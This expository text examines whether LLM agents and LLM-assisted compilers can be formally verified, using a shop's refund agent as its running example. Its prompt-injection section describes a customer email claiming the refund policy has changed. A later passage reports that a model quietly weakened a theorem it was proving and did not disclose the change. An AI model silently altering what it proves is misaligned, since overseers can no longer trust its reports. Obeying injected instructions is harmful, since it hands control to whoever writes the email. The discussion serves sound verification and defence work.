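Suppose the shop's owner notices the number and changes it to 100. The owner now has a formal specification that the agent never refunds more than 100 euros unless a manager has agreed. Could anyone prove that the agent meets it? Sceptics point out that a language model's answers are partly random, that nobody wrote its rules, that it may follow instructions in the emails it reads, and that its maker keeps replacing it. They often treat these points as a single objection, but each affects a theorem differently, and randomness is the least serious obstacle.

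### Random answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate routine, the sampler, picks one. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the sampler always picks the token with the highest score.

Refinement allows randomness, since the implementation can choose in any way among the behaviours that the specification allows. If the agent words its apologies differently from one customer to the next, it still meets a specification that only concerns refunds.

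However, refinement fails even if an agent makes an unapproved 200-euro refund only once in a million emails. Ordinary sampling gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle the model can write any text, including an order for an unapproved refund. Some samplers consider only the highest-scoring tokens, which reduces the set of possible answers but doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are acceptable. A useful theorem about a sampled model therefore has to bound the probability of an unapproved refund, or cover a larger system in which another program can stop one.

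Randomness also rules out CompCert's method of proof, which relies on the compiled code being deterministic. Leroy dealt with variation from the outside world by holding it fixed, and a proof about a model could do the same with the sampler's random numbers. These come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, so fixing the seed would give each prompt only one answer, provided that nothing else varied.

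### Mistaking a varying call for a function

A proof can go wrong if it relies on the false assumption that a call always gives the same answer. Monniaux and Boulmé demonstrate this with a few lines of code. In Coq, as in mathematics, a function called twice with the same argument returns the same value. CompCert also uses code written in OCaml, a programming language whose functions can keep state between calls. To use an OCaml function in Coq, a programmer declares its name and type and specifies which OCaml code to run.

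Their example declares a function `f` that takes no input and returns a number. Its OCaml code is a counter that returns 1 on the first call and 2 on the second. Another line defines `z` as the result of testing whether `f()` equals `f()`. Coq proves that `z` is true because both sides are the same expression, but `z` is false when the program runs. Coq's reasoning is valid, but the declaration wrongly presents `f` as a mathematical function, and Coq never checks the declaration against the OCaml code.

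The same thing can happen without a counter. OCaml has a quick test for whether two values are stored at the same place in memory. If x and y are separately stored copies of the number 1, Coq treats them as identical and proves that this test gives the same result for x and x as for x and y. But in the running program, it returns true for x and x and false for x and y.

CompCert takes a small risk of this kind. Its register allocator is an OCaml routine that Coq treats as a pure function, one whose result depends only on its arguments. A few of the routine's variables keep their values between calls, so it might produce two different allocations for the same input. Monniaux and Boulmé think the compiler is unlikely to call the routine twice and go wrong because the results differ, but they say this isn't obviously impossible.

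Their remedy is a "may-return" model, which CompCert-KVX, a version of the compiler for another processor, uses for some of its OCaml routines. The proof uses the statement that f(x) *may return* y instead of the statement that f(x) equals y. If one call to f(x) returns a and another returns b, it does not follow that a equals b. The proof can use only facts that hold for every value the call might return. The memory test fits this model well. If it returns true, the two values are equal, and if it returns false, nothing follows about whether they are equal.

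Proofs in this model take more work, and any code that calls such a routine, directly or indirectly, has to adopt the model too. Applying it consistently would mean rewriting a significant part of CompCert. CompCert-KVX avoids this by exiting the model at one point, without a proof that doing so is safe.

Language models invite the same mistake. Imagine that the shop's program asks a model whether an order is large, and does so in two places with the same prompt:

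- if the model answers "large", the program asks the manager;
- if the model answers "not large", the program issues the refund.

A verifier that treats the model as a pure function would prove that exactly one of these happens for each order. But the model may answer "large" the first time and "not large" the second, so the manager receives a question about money that the customer already has. If the answers come in the opposite order, the program does nothing and the customer never hears back. In the may-return model, the proof has to cover all four pairs of answers, so it fails and exposes the bug. Calling the model once and using the stored answer in both places fixes the bug, and the proof then succeeds whichever answer the model gives.

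### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero is easier, but it does not guarantee the same output each time, even though the sampler then makes no random choices. Anthropic states in *Method*, a reference page for programmers, that results will not be fully deterministic even at this setting. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

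The variation starts with rounding. Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A model's scores come from many long sums, and the server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how batch size affects the order of addition. With one request, the graphics processor (GPU) may split the sum of four numbers between two of its units and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there is enough work to give each unit whole sums, and it adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The last digits of a score can therefore depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one scores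 higher.

Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that language models' results vary because parallel parts of the chip finish in an unpredictable order. Its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates the sampler's randomness, which a seed controls, from the numerical effects that a seed doesn't control.

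Batch size isn't always the only cause. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a single request by itself on one type of GPU and still got different answers until they switched off a default software component. At the 280th step, one token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the ranking of two candidate tokens.

Once two answers differ by a token, they usually drift apart, because each new token depends on those before it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference and almost none immediately after it. The differences can also affect actions. Qi and colleagues tried 188 requests that required a function call, and in two cases the call changed when only the shape of the batch did. In the shop, whether the agent asks the manager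 might depend on how many other people are using the same server.

Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of addition for every batch size, but the server then can't use some of its fastest methods. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the faster of its two reproducible versions. Gond and colleagues found that making one request reproducible can slow down the others too. Their server produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 had to be reproducible. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 per cent.

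Newer systems keep the fast methods and control the shape of the batch instead. One version of BlockLock takes less than 1 per cent longer than ordinary batching. But the guarantee applies only while the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of GPUs also change a model's responses, most of all in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps.

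Reproducibility would make the model a pure function, so the two calls in the shop's program would always agree, but their answers could still be wrong. Adding a comma to the email would make it a different prompt, and the model may answer it differently.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Learned rules don't make a theorem impossible in principle, because a trained network is still a precisely defined calculation. But CompCert's proof covers, case by case, what the compiler does with each construct of the source language. A proof about a network is hard to divide this way because nobody can identify the part of the network that handles, for example, large refunds.

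The prompt could supply the missing rules if models reliably applied any formal semantics they received. Such a model would be a general interpreter, and people could reason about those rules instead of the network. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. It defined a small version of C and gave models a program along with the language's complete semantics as formal rules. The models had to predict the final values of the program's variables.

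The researchers then changed the rules in two ways. In the "swapped" version, familiar symbols exchanged meanings, so that `+` meant subtraction and `<` meant "greater than". In the "new symbols" version, the operators and keywords became letters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that rarely appears in training data. In both versions, the rules in the prompt defined every symbol. The notation itself was not the obstacle, because most of the models had matched individual rules to English descriptions almost perfectly in a preliminary test.

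The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the three models tested on both short and long programs. People wrote the short programs, which have a median length of 19 lines, and a random generator produced the long ones, which have a median length of 794.

| | Short, standard | Short, swapped | Short, new symbols | Long, standard | Long, swapped | Long, new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
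| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 | 69 | 39 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 | 55 | 17 | 23 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 | 15 | 0 | 1 |

Swapping the meanings of familiar symbols reduced accuracy more than introducing unknown symbols. The model has to use the rules in the prompt to interpret an unknown symbol, but it can interpret `+` using what it learned in training. QwQ was right about 98 per cent of the short programs under the standard rules and 7 per cent under the swapped ones. It scored 71 per cent when given the same swapped rules in another formal notation, so the choice of notation can also affect accuracy a great deal.

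High scores under the standard rules are weak evidence that a model used them. With no rules in the prompt, GPT-5-mini still got every short program right, and the other two models in the table scored 93 per cent. Another task required a full record of each run, listing every rule applied and every intermediate state. Only four of the eleven models ever produced a correct record. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got at most 35 per cent right, and only on short programs.

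All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini's near-perfect scores on short programs suggest that newer models will be less likely to fall back on familiar meanings, but a high score on a sample of programs does not prove anything about the rest.

The same problem could arise in the shop. Suppose the owner's specification defines "large" by weight, because heavy parcels are expensive to return. A model trained on thousands of refund policies may still use price instead. Putting the definition in the prompt makes it part of the model's input, but whether the model follows it depends on its training.

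### Text that becomes an instruction

A C program may contain the text "delete all files" as a string constant, such as a button label. The compiler copies those characters into the compiled code without acting on them. The grammar of C determines which parts of the source are commands and which are data, and the semantics keeps that distinction.

Ordinary software sometimes fails to keep instructions separate from data. A program may build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. The standard fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

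Language models have no equivalent border. The owner's instruction and the customer's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model processes all of them with the same calculation. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the owner's text priority, but that priority is a learned tendency. A customer might write that the shop has changed its policy and now refunds every order without asking. If the model acts on this sentence as though the owner had written it, the sentence is an injected instruction.

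A rule against obeying emails wouldn't solve the problem, because the shop may well want the agent to follow an instruction like "Please send the refund to my new card." Someone has to specify which questions the agent should use the email to answer, such as what arrived broken, and which it should answer without regard to the email, such as how much it may refund without asking.

In the formula for an interpreter, I(S) ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B, the owner's instruction S appears on both sides. If a customer injects an instruction, the model acts on a different instruction, partly written by the customer, while the right-hand side still contains the owner's. The formula still makes sense, but it is probably false for an unprotected agent.

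Injected instructions also weaken the evidence from testing. If the agent makes an unapproved refund for one in a million ordinary emails, the owner can estimate the losses and perhaps accept them. But someone who wants money will look for an unusual email that triggers a refund and send it repeatedly. A theorem about all emails would cover that email too, while a success rate on typical emails is weak evidence about how the agent handles it. Defences that limit what the agent can do, whatever it reads, belong to runtime monitoring.

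### A new set of weights

The weights are the numbers that training produces. A proof about one set of weights doesn't apply to another, just as a proof about one program doesn't apply to a different program. When CompCert's developers modify a pass, the proof assistant rechecks the proofs and reports any that no longer hold. Training can change all of a model's weights at once, and a team that has only tested the old model has to repeat its tests.

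Companies that rent a model can't keep it indefinitely. This doesn't rule out a correctness theorem about the model, but it limits how long the theorem is useful. For example, AWS's page on Claude Opus 4.7 gives a launch date of 16 April 2026, and AWS promises availability only until 16 April 2027.

Moving to a new version of a model can also break the program that uses it. Anthropic warned customers moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 that they could no longer set the temperature together with a related sampling option. A program that sets both gets an error, so its developers notice. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many AI providers, the newer model ignores the temperature setting. A program that relies on temperature zero keeps running without an error, even though the setting no longer has any effect.

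Customers who can't inspect a model's weights or settings have no direct way to tell whether it has changed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that users complained for weeks in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had quietly become worse. Some suspected that Anthropic had reduced its quality to save computing power. The company denied making any changes to redirect computing resources to other projects. Any theorem about a model would therefore have to name the weights, serving software and settings it covers, and the shop would need assurance that it was getting those.

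### What could be proved of the network itself

With the weights and the arithmetic fixed, the claim "no email of up to 100 tokens leads to an unapproved refund at temperature zero" is either true or false. Nobody could check it by trying every email, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ emails of exactly 100 tokens.

Tools that verify neural networks avoid this by checking whole ranges of inputs at once. They calculate the range of values that each layer can pass to the next, or turn the network into equations and inequalities for a solver. In 2017, researchers used a tool called Reluplex to prove properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons. Exact methods can take exponentially longer as networks grow, while approximate ranges tend to become too wide to be useful. For transformers, the type of network behind language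 models, researchers have proved accuracy bounds for toy models, such as ones trained to pick the largest of a few numbers, whereas the models that shops use have billions of weights.

Faster tools wouldn't solve the other problem, which is stating the property to be proved. For an aircraft, an engineer can describe a dangerous approach as a range of distances, angles and speeds. The limit of 100 euros is just as easy to write down, but "the order arrived damaged" doesn't correspond to any known range of inputs, and nobody can tell from the email alone whether the customer is telling the truth.

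Proofs can cover large models if they concern how the software runs the network rather than what the network has learned. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a serving program with a machine-checked proof of determinism. The proof shows that if two requests have the same prompt and initial sampler state, and run with the same weights, hardware and software, their scores and tokens are bit-for-bit identical at every position that both answers reach. This holds regardless of which other requests are in the batch and whether the server reuses stored work from an earlier request.

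The proof has two parts. In the first, Qin and colleagues used Verus to show that whatever the server stores for reuse equals what it would compute afresh from the same text. This part treats each numerical operation on the GPU as an unknown function, so the proof doesn't need to consider what the weights do. In the second, a separate tool proves that each GPU program performs the same operations in the same order for a given request, whatever else is in the batch. Together, the two parts prove that the answer depends only on the prompt and the sampler, as long as the configuration stays the same.

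Ordinary tests have missed cases that such a theorem covers. Qin and colleagues examined the reproducible modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. On one small Google model, each of the four configurations they tried gave different scores in some cases. On another model, one SGLang configuration matched in every comparison when only the batch changed, but in just 3 of 384 when the server processed existing text in one go instead of generating it token by token. Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It was faster than vLLM's reproducible modes, but slower than SGLang's and than both programs' ordinary modes.

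Qin and colleagues state that determinism is not functional correctness, since a deterministic system could still compute the wrong scores. A stronger theorem could show that the server computes the scores prescribed by the network's mathematical definition, which would take the place of the source program in CompCert's theorem. This would rule out errors introduced by the serving software, but if the network's own scores favour an unapproved refund of 200 euros, a correct server would reproduce those scores.

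## Can each output of an untrusted model be checked instead?

When nobody can prove a translator correct, each translation it produces may still be checkable. Compiler writers call this translation validation. A compiler proof has to cover every program the compiler could receive, whereas a validator checks only one translation at a time. The check also doesn't depend on how the translator works.

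### How translation validation works

The method needs two programs. The translator turns a source program S into compiled code C, and it may be too complicated to verify. The validator takes both S and C and tries to establish that S ≈ C, where ≈ again stands for refinement or another preservation property. If it succeeds, it returns "true" and the user gets C. Otherwise it returns "false" and the user gets an error message.

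A validator will sometimes return "false" for a correct translation. Leroy points out that S ≈ C is undecidable in general, so no program can give the right answer for every S and C. A validator therefore has to return "false" whenever it can't establish the relation. A validator for one particular optimisation can still recognise every correct result, because it has only one kind of change to deal with.

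A validator with a bug might approve a faulty translation. Leroy calls a validator *verified* if it comes with a formal proof that

∀S, C: Validate(S, C) = true ⇒ S ≈ C

He combines a verified validator with an unverified compiler, Comp, to make a new compiler, Comp′, which handles a program S in three steps:

1. Run Comp on S. If Comp reports an error, report an error.
2. If Comp returns code C, run Validate on S and C.
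3. If the result is "true", return OK(C). Otherwise, report an error.

Leroy proves that Comp′ is a verified compiler in the same sense as CompCert. Comp′ returns OK(C) only in step 3, after Validate(S, C) has returned "true", and the validator's own proof then gives S ≈ C. The proof does not depend on any property of Comp. In optimisation passes, where the source and target languages are often the same, Comp′ can also return S unchanged after a failed check, so the user loses some speed but still gets a working program.

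Translation validation saves work if the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler. *ForTress* (2026), a paper about translating Fortran into Python with language models, notes that production compilers already use it at substantial scale.

### Validation in CompCert and seL4

CompCert itself contains an unverified translator, which assigns variables to registers. A processor has only a few registers, often 16 or 32, while a function may have hundreds of variables, so a compiler has to decide which variables can share a register. Two variables can't share one if the program needs both values at the same time. Finding a good assignment is a hard search problem, but checking a finished one is easy.

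CompCert's developers wrote the search in OCaml and proved nothing about it. A checker that they wrote and proved correct in Coq examines every result. It works backwards through the compiled code, tracking which register or memory slot has to hold which variable. If an instruction overwrites a value that the program still needs, compilation stops with an error. A bad assignment can therefore make CompCert reject a program but not produce wrong code, apart from the small risk that comes from treating the OCaml routine as a pure function.

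The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, used validation for a whole compiler, GCC. They had already proved in Isabelle, another proof assistant, that the kernel's C code meets its specification, and they wanted a similar guarantee for the machine code. CompCert could not provide this directly, because its theorem concerns its own mathematical version of C, written in Coq, while the kernel proof used a different version, written in Isabelle. Combining the theorems would have required a proof that the two versions agree. GCC also optimised the code more heavily than CompCert did.

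In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein instead compiled the kernel with an unmodified GCC and checked the result. One tool turned the machine code into mathematical functions and proved that they describe it accurately. Another turned the C code into the same form, using the semantics from the kernel proof. Automatic solvers then showed, one function at a time, that the machine code refines the C code. The check covered about 9,500 lines of C at GCC's first level of optimisation, and most of the kernel at the second level. It left out the parts written directly in assembly.

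### Proofs supplied by the producer

Validation is easier if the compiler provides hints, such as which register holds which variable. At the extreme, the compiler attaches a complete proof of S ≈ C, and the validator only has to check it.

Proof-carrying code also relies on a proof from the producer, but it doesn't compare C with the source program. The compiler returns C with a certificate, a proof that C ⊨ Spec for some specification, typically that the program never accesses memory outside its own area. The recipient checks the certificate and doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the program or the compiler. Certificates can be short because a specialised checker can reconstruct much of the proof from a few hints. For Java bytecode, the form in which Java programs usually reach users, type annotations are enough.

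*Keel* (2026) applies proof-carrying code to Linux, which lets users load small programs, called BPF programs, into the running kernel. Keel's checker runs inside the kernel and has been proved to accept only valid certificates. Its developers tested it on about 64 million randomly altered certificates, and it never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The same test exposed five bugs in another system's unverified checker.

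### Putting a language model in the translator's place

Leroy's theorem assumes nothing about Comp, so Comp can be a language model. The model might give a different answer each time, its maker might replace it overnight, or it might follow an instruction injected through a comment in the source program. Such unreliability makes error messages more frequent, but it doesn't get a wrong translation past a verified validator. The program around the model has to release exactly the text that passed the check, not the result of a second call.

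A language model can also write the proof, and can try to prove properties that an ordinary compiler could never prove automatically. It can start from a specification instead of a program, but refinement then lets the model decide anything the specification leaves open. One specification for finding the common elements of two arrays, for example, allowed a program that always returns an empty list.

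*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) presents a programming language that removes these choices. Programmers write only specifications, and a language model writes the code. The compiler accepts a function only if the model proves that the function's specification allows exactly one output for each permitted input.

Their first example is a function that finds the largest number in a list. Its specification has three parts:

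- the list has at least one element (the precondition);
- the result r is in the list;
- every x in the list is less than or equal to r.

None of these lines describes how to find the number. Write pre(x) for the precondition on an input x, and q(x, o) for the statement that output o meets the specification for that input. The model first has to prove that an acceptable output exists:

∀x: pre(x) ⇒ ∃o: q(x, o)

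It also has to prove that the specification is unambiguous:

∀x, o₁, o₂: pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

Suppose o₁ and o₂ both meet the largest-number specification for the same list. Since o₁ is in the list and nothing in the list is greater than o₂, we have o₁ ≤ o₂. By the same argument, o₂ ≤ o₁, so they are equal. If the programmer forgot to require that r is in the list, then 7 and 8 would both be acceptable for [3, 7], and the compiler would reject the specification. If the programmer forgot the precondition, existence would fail because no output meets the specification for the empty list.

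The faulty specification for common elements would fail too, because it accepts both [4] and [5] for the same arrays. The corrected version with "if and only if" would also fail, because it accepts both [4, 5] and [5, 4]. The programmer would also have to specify the order.

The same test would catch a refund rule that lets the agent pick any limit between 50 and 500 euros, but not a rule that clearly states a single, wrong limit.

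### How Djinnlang compiles a specification

A conventional program, the translator, first turns the specification into Dafny, leaving blanks for the code and proofs. The model fills in the blanks, and Dafny's verifier checks the result. Any error messages go back to the model for another attempt. Once everything passes, the ordinary Dafny compiler produces an executable.

Existence and unambiguity concern only the specification. The model must also write an implementation that always terminates and prove that the implementation's output satisfies q. If the programmer lists further properties of the result, the model must prove that they follow from the specification. It must also prove that every function the specification calls receives inputs that meet that function's precondition.

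A model could make its task easier by changing what it has to prove. To prevent this, the translator regenerates the Dafny specification before each check and confirms that every obligation appears word for word in the model's file. It also rejects files that contain Dafny's commands for assuming something without proof.

Not every definition has to be unambiguous. Programmers can define a relation that allows several results, such as "one list is a rearrangement of another", and use it to define a function that allows only one. For example, sorting a list of integers means rearranging it in ascending order, which leaves only one possible result. Programmers can also define a function as the inverse of another. Once they have specified how to print an integer, the function that reads an integer from text only needs to return the number that prints as that text.

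Henniger and colleagues encourage programmers to repeat themselves, because a contradiction stops compilation. One of their examples specifies how to print a number's digits and adds that no character may be greater than "9". If the programmer types 100 instead of 10 in the formula for a digit, the two statements conflict and the compiler reports the error.

### What Djinnlang costs

The researchers had Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each implement specifications for a Sudoku solver, a data compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Neither model could change the specifications. Both met all 256 obligations in a single run, though they could retry after error messages during that run. Each then had one round to make its programs faster.

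The table gives the time and estimated price of the first accepted version, and the running times before and after the optimisation round. The test inputs were a set of hard puzzles, 4 megabytes of text and a program of one billion steps.

| | Sudoku solver | Compressor | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of specification | 70 | 81 | 166 |
| Obligations | 61 | 63 | 132 |
| Fable: time and price | 1.8 hours, $51 | 6.3 hours, $236 | 1.3 hours, $73 |
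| Astra: time and price | 13 minutes, $4.31 | 23 minutes, $8.87 | 13 minutes, $3.02 |
| Fable: seconds, before and after | 0.65, 0.13 | 0.91, 0.63 | 76.9, 18.5 |
| Astra: seconds, before and after | over 900, 47.8 | crashed, 25.6 | 211.7, 189.3 |

Astra compiled far more cheaply, but its programs were slower. The researchers stopped its first Sudoku solver after 15 minutes without a result, and its first compressor ran out of stack space almost immediately. Both programs had passed verification. The proofs guarantee that a program terminates with the right output, but, like CompCert's theorem, they do not cover running time or memory use.

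Djinnlang's translator is written in Djinnlang and is much larger than the test programs. Its 4,088 lines of specification produced 2,106 obligations, which Astra proved in nearly 32,000 lines. This took several days and would have cost about $1,950 at list prices. While the researchers were still drafting the specification, errors in the draft made four obligations impossible to prove.

They expect the worst failures to be those where a model finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, because the programmer then can't tell whether the specification is contradictory, the proof is difficult or the model is too weak. This didn't happen with any of the four programs. The language doesn't support threads that share memory. It can fix the order of a program's outside actions, but it can't yet express rules about a whole trace, such as "every file that the program opens is eventually closed".

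### What models can now prove

Djinnlang's proofs are about fairly small programs. Language models have also produced proofs about a compiler and about widely used libraries.

CertiCoq is a verified compiler for programs written in Rocq. One of its passes gives every intermediate result a name, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y be g(x), then compute f(y)". Experts had spent several months proving a related pass correct, and an attempt to prove this one by hand had stalled. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proved this pass correct in about 96 hours, using the experts' proof as a template. The new proof is 7,783 lines long, and the template is 5,294.

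Paraskevopoulou planned the work in phases, chose which case to tackle next and explained some of the reasoning in English. The model wrote the proof, apart from two commands near the end of one file that she fixed by hand. The model sometimes worked alone for hours. She didn't record how much time she spent supervising it, so the 96 hours can't be compared directly with the experts' months.

Paraskevopoulou was most concerned about the time the model changed the theorem. It was trying to prove that a source program that runs forever still runs forever after compilation. The usual method counts steps and requires the compiled program to take at least as many as the source. This pass can reduce the number, for example from three steps to two when one variable is applied to another. The model removed the requirement from the statement and proved the weaker version without reporting the change.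 She noticed when the weaker statement turned out to be useless for the final theorem, which now covers only programs that terminate. Djinnlang's word-for-word comparison guards against this kind of change, but it needs a fixed statement, and here the model was writing the statements too.

Once such a proof is complete, the compiler pass needs no further checks and no language model. The proofs that Anthropic published in October 2026 are instead about individual compiled programs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

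The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of random inputs. Each test has a harness, a short program that passes an input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these tests. They establish that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, while fuzzing can only test a sample of those inputs. A normal exit means there was no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a condition the programmer has told the program to check).

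Nobody had to write a new specification, because the harness serves as one. *Pre-QED* (2026), which discusses the method under the name OSS-Verify, explains that some harnesses test for more than crashes. If a harness compresses data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, then a proof that the harness never fails also proves that decompression recovers the original data. But if a harness only calls a function and doesn't check the result, the proof doesn't show that the result is correct. *Pre-QED* also questions whether harnesses written for fuzzing suit verification.

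The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to a Russian-language news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. People hardly need to read the proofs, since the proof checker does that, but generating them takes so many tokens that *Pre-QED* lists token use among the first things to reduce. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML-parsing library libexpat.

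A compiler bug can't invalidate a proof about compiled code. But the proof applies only to the exact machine code and the model of the computer that it uses, in this case single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simplified Linux environment. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports that two security companies used language models and expert guidance to produce a proof for a complete x86 program running under Linux.

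Microsoft divides the work in a similar way for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, AI agents write the proofs, conventional tools check them, and people focus on reviewing the main properties and the formal version of each cryptographic standard.

### A high score on tests

*LEGO-Compiler* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also used language models to translate programs, in this case from C into assembly, but without proving anything. Models of the time failed on long functions, including one of about 200 lines in a standard benchmark. To handle such functions, LEGO-Compiler first has the model give every variable a unique name and a place in memory. It then splits each function into blocks, has the model translate them separately and joins the results. If the finished code fails to assemble,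 crashes or gives a wrong result, LEGO-Compiler sends the error back to the model for repair.

The system's compiled code passed the tests for more than 99 per cent of the programs in ExeBench, a large collection of C programs with tests, and for 97.9 per cent of a set of established benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues prove that correct translations of the blocks combine into a correct translation of the whole, but not that the model translates each block correctly.

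The difference matters for errors that show up only on unusual inputs. Processors have separate instructions for comparing signed numbers, which can be negative, and unsigned numbers, which can't. If the model uses the signed comparison for two 32-bit unsigned numbers, the result is right when both are below 2³¹ but wrong when only one is. Tests with small numbers would all pass. A verified validator would have to reject the code, because the source and the compiled program behave differently on some inputs.

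*More with Less* (2026) describes a system for translating parallel scientific programs that uses an even weaker test. The automatic check accepts a translation if the program exits without an error code and prints no word that indicates failure, so a program that does nothing would pass. The researchers acknowledge that such false positives can inflate the success rate, so they have a second language model examine the source program and the output. It may find mistakes the first check missed, but it can also approve a bad translation.

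C and assembly both have formal semantics, so a verified validator could replace the tests in LEGO-Compiler. It might well reject some correct translations, and the success rate would probably fall below 99 per cent. But every translation it accepted would be guaranteed correct for all inputs.

### When the source is an email

Each proof above relates a program to a formal text, which may be another program, a specification or a test harness. A machine must also be able to establish the relation or check a proof of it. Models that translate between formal languages meet both conditions.

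The shop's support agent acts directly on what it reads, and its output is a proposed action, such as an 80-euro refund for a particular order. A program can still compare the amount with the 100-euro limit and look up whether the order belongs to the customer who wrote the email, but it can't establish that the order arrived damaged. A sound validator would therefore have to return "false" every time. The agent would never issue a refund, just as the compiler that answers every program with an error message never produces any code.

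Asking the model for a proof wouldn't help. It could prove that the rule requires a refund *if* the order arrived damaged, but it would have to take the customer's word for the damage.

The shop could instead have a model translate its formal refund rule into a program, with a proof that the program follows the rule for every amount and every order. But one of the program's inputs would be whether the item was damaged, and someone would still have to read the email to fill that in.

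## What must still be trusted when a model's work is checked by machine?

The shop's refund program could come with a machine-checked proof that it follows the refund rule. The shop would still depend on the proof checker, the compiler that turns the program into machine code, and the person who typed 100 into the rule. These belong to the guarantee's trusted computing base, which is everything whose failure could make the guarantee false without any check detecting it. Calling a part "trusted" in this sense doesn't imply that it is reliable.

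### CompCert's trusted parts

Monniaux and Boulmé went through CompCert's trusted computing base part by part and looked up which parts had produced bugs.

| Trusted part | What could go wrong | Known bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Coq's proof checker | It accepts a proof of something false | About one critical bug a year in Coq, none known to have affected CompCert |
| Extraction, which turns Coq code into OCaml | The compiler that runs differs from the one with the proof | None known to cause wrong code |
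| Hand-written OCaml that the proved code calls | It breaks an assumption in the proof | None |
| Front end, which reads the C file | The proof covers a different program from the one in the file | Two, in rarely used corners of C |
| Formal models of C and of each processor | The theorem is about the wrong language or machine | A few subtle ones |
| Final expansion and printing of instructions | The printed instruction differs from the proved one | Most of those found |

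CompCert also needs an outside assembler and linker to turn its assembly code into an executable, and it needs the target system's C library.

To trust Coq's logic, we only have to trust a small core called the kernel. The parts of Coq that help people write proofs can be unreliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. But if a kernel bug lets through a proof of a contradiction, every other statement can be proved from it, including "this compiler is correct". Several of Coq's past kernel bugs were in the check that recursive functions terminate.

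The bugs that did affect CompCert were more mundane. In one front-end bug, a C program had a global array of three characters and, inside a function, a local array of four with the same name. The program computed the size of the array with that name on the same line as the local declaration. The C standard required the result to be 4, but CompCert gave 3, which the verified passes then compiled correctly.

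At the other end of the compiler, a long list in OCaml gives the text to print for each instruction. In CompCert-KVX, a version for another processor, the entry for "nand" printed "and", which computes the opposite result. The compiler rarely chooses that instruction, so the mistake survived until the developers tested it on randomly generated programs. Another bug affected the routine for copying blocks of memory on four processor families, producing wrong code that assembled and linked without errors.

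A third kind of bug was in CompCert's processor model, which lists the registers each instruction may overwrite. For some instructions, the list was incomplete. No compiled program went wrong, because CompCert never kept lasting values in the registers missing from the list. But a developer could have added an optimisation that did, proved it correct against the faulty list, and ended up with a compiler that generated wrong code even though every proof went through.

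Random testing points to the same weak spots. Yang, Chen and colleagues describe Csmith, the generator that found the 325 compiler bugs mentioned at the start, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Csmith found errors in CompCert too, but in the unverified parts. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes their conclusion that CompCert had none of the bugs they found in the middle of every other compiler, where most optimisation happens. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find any wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

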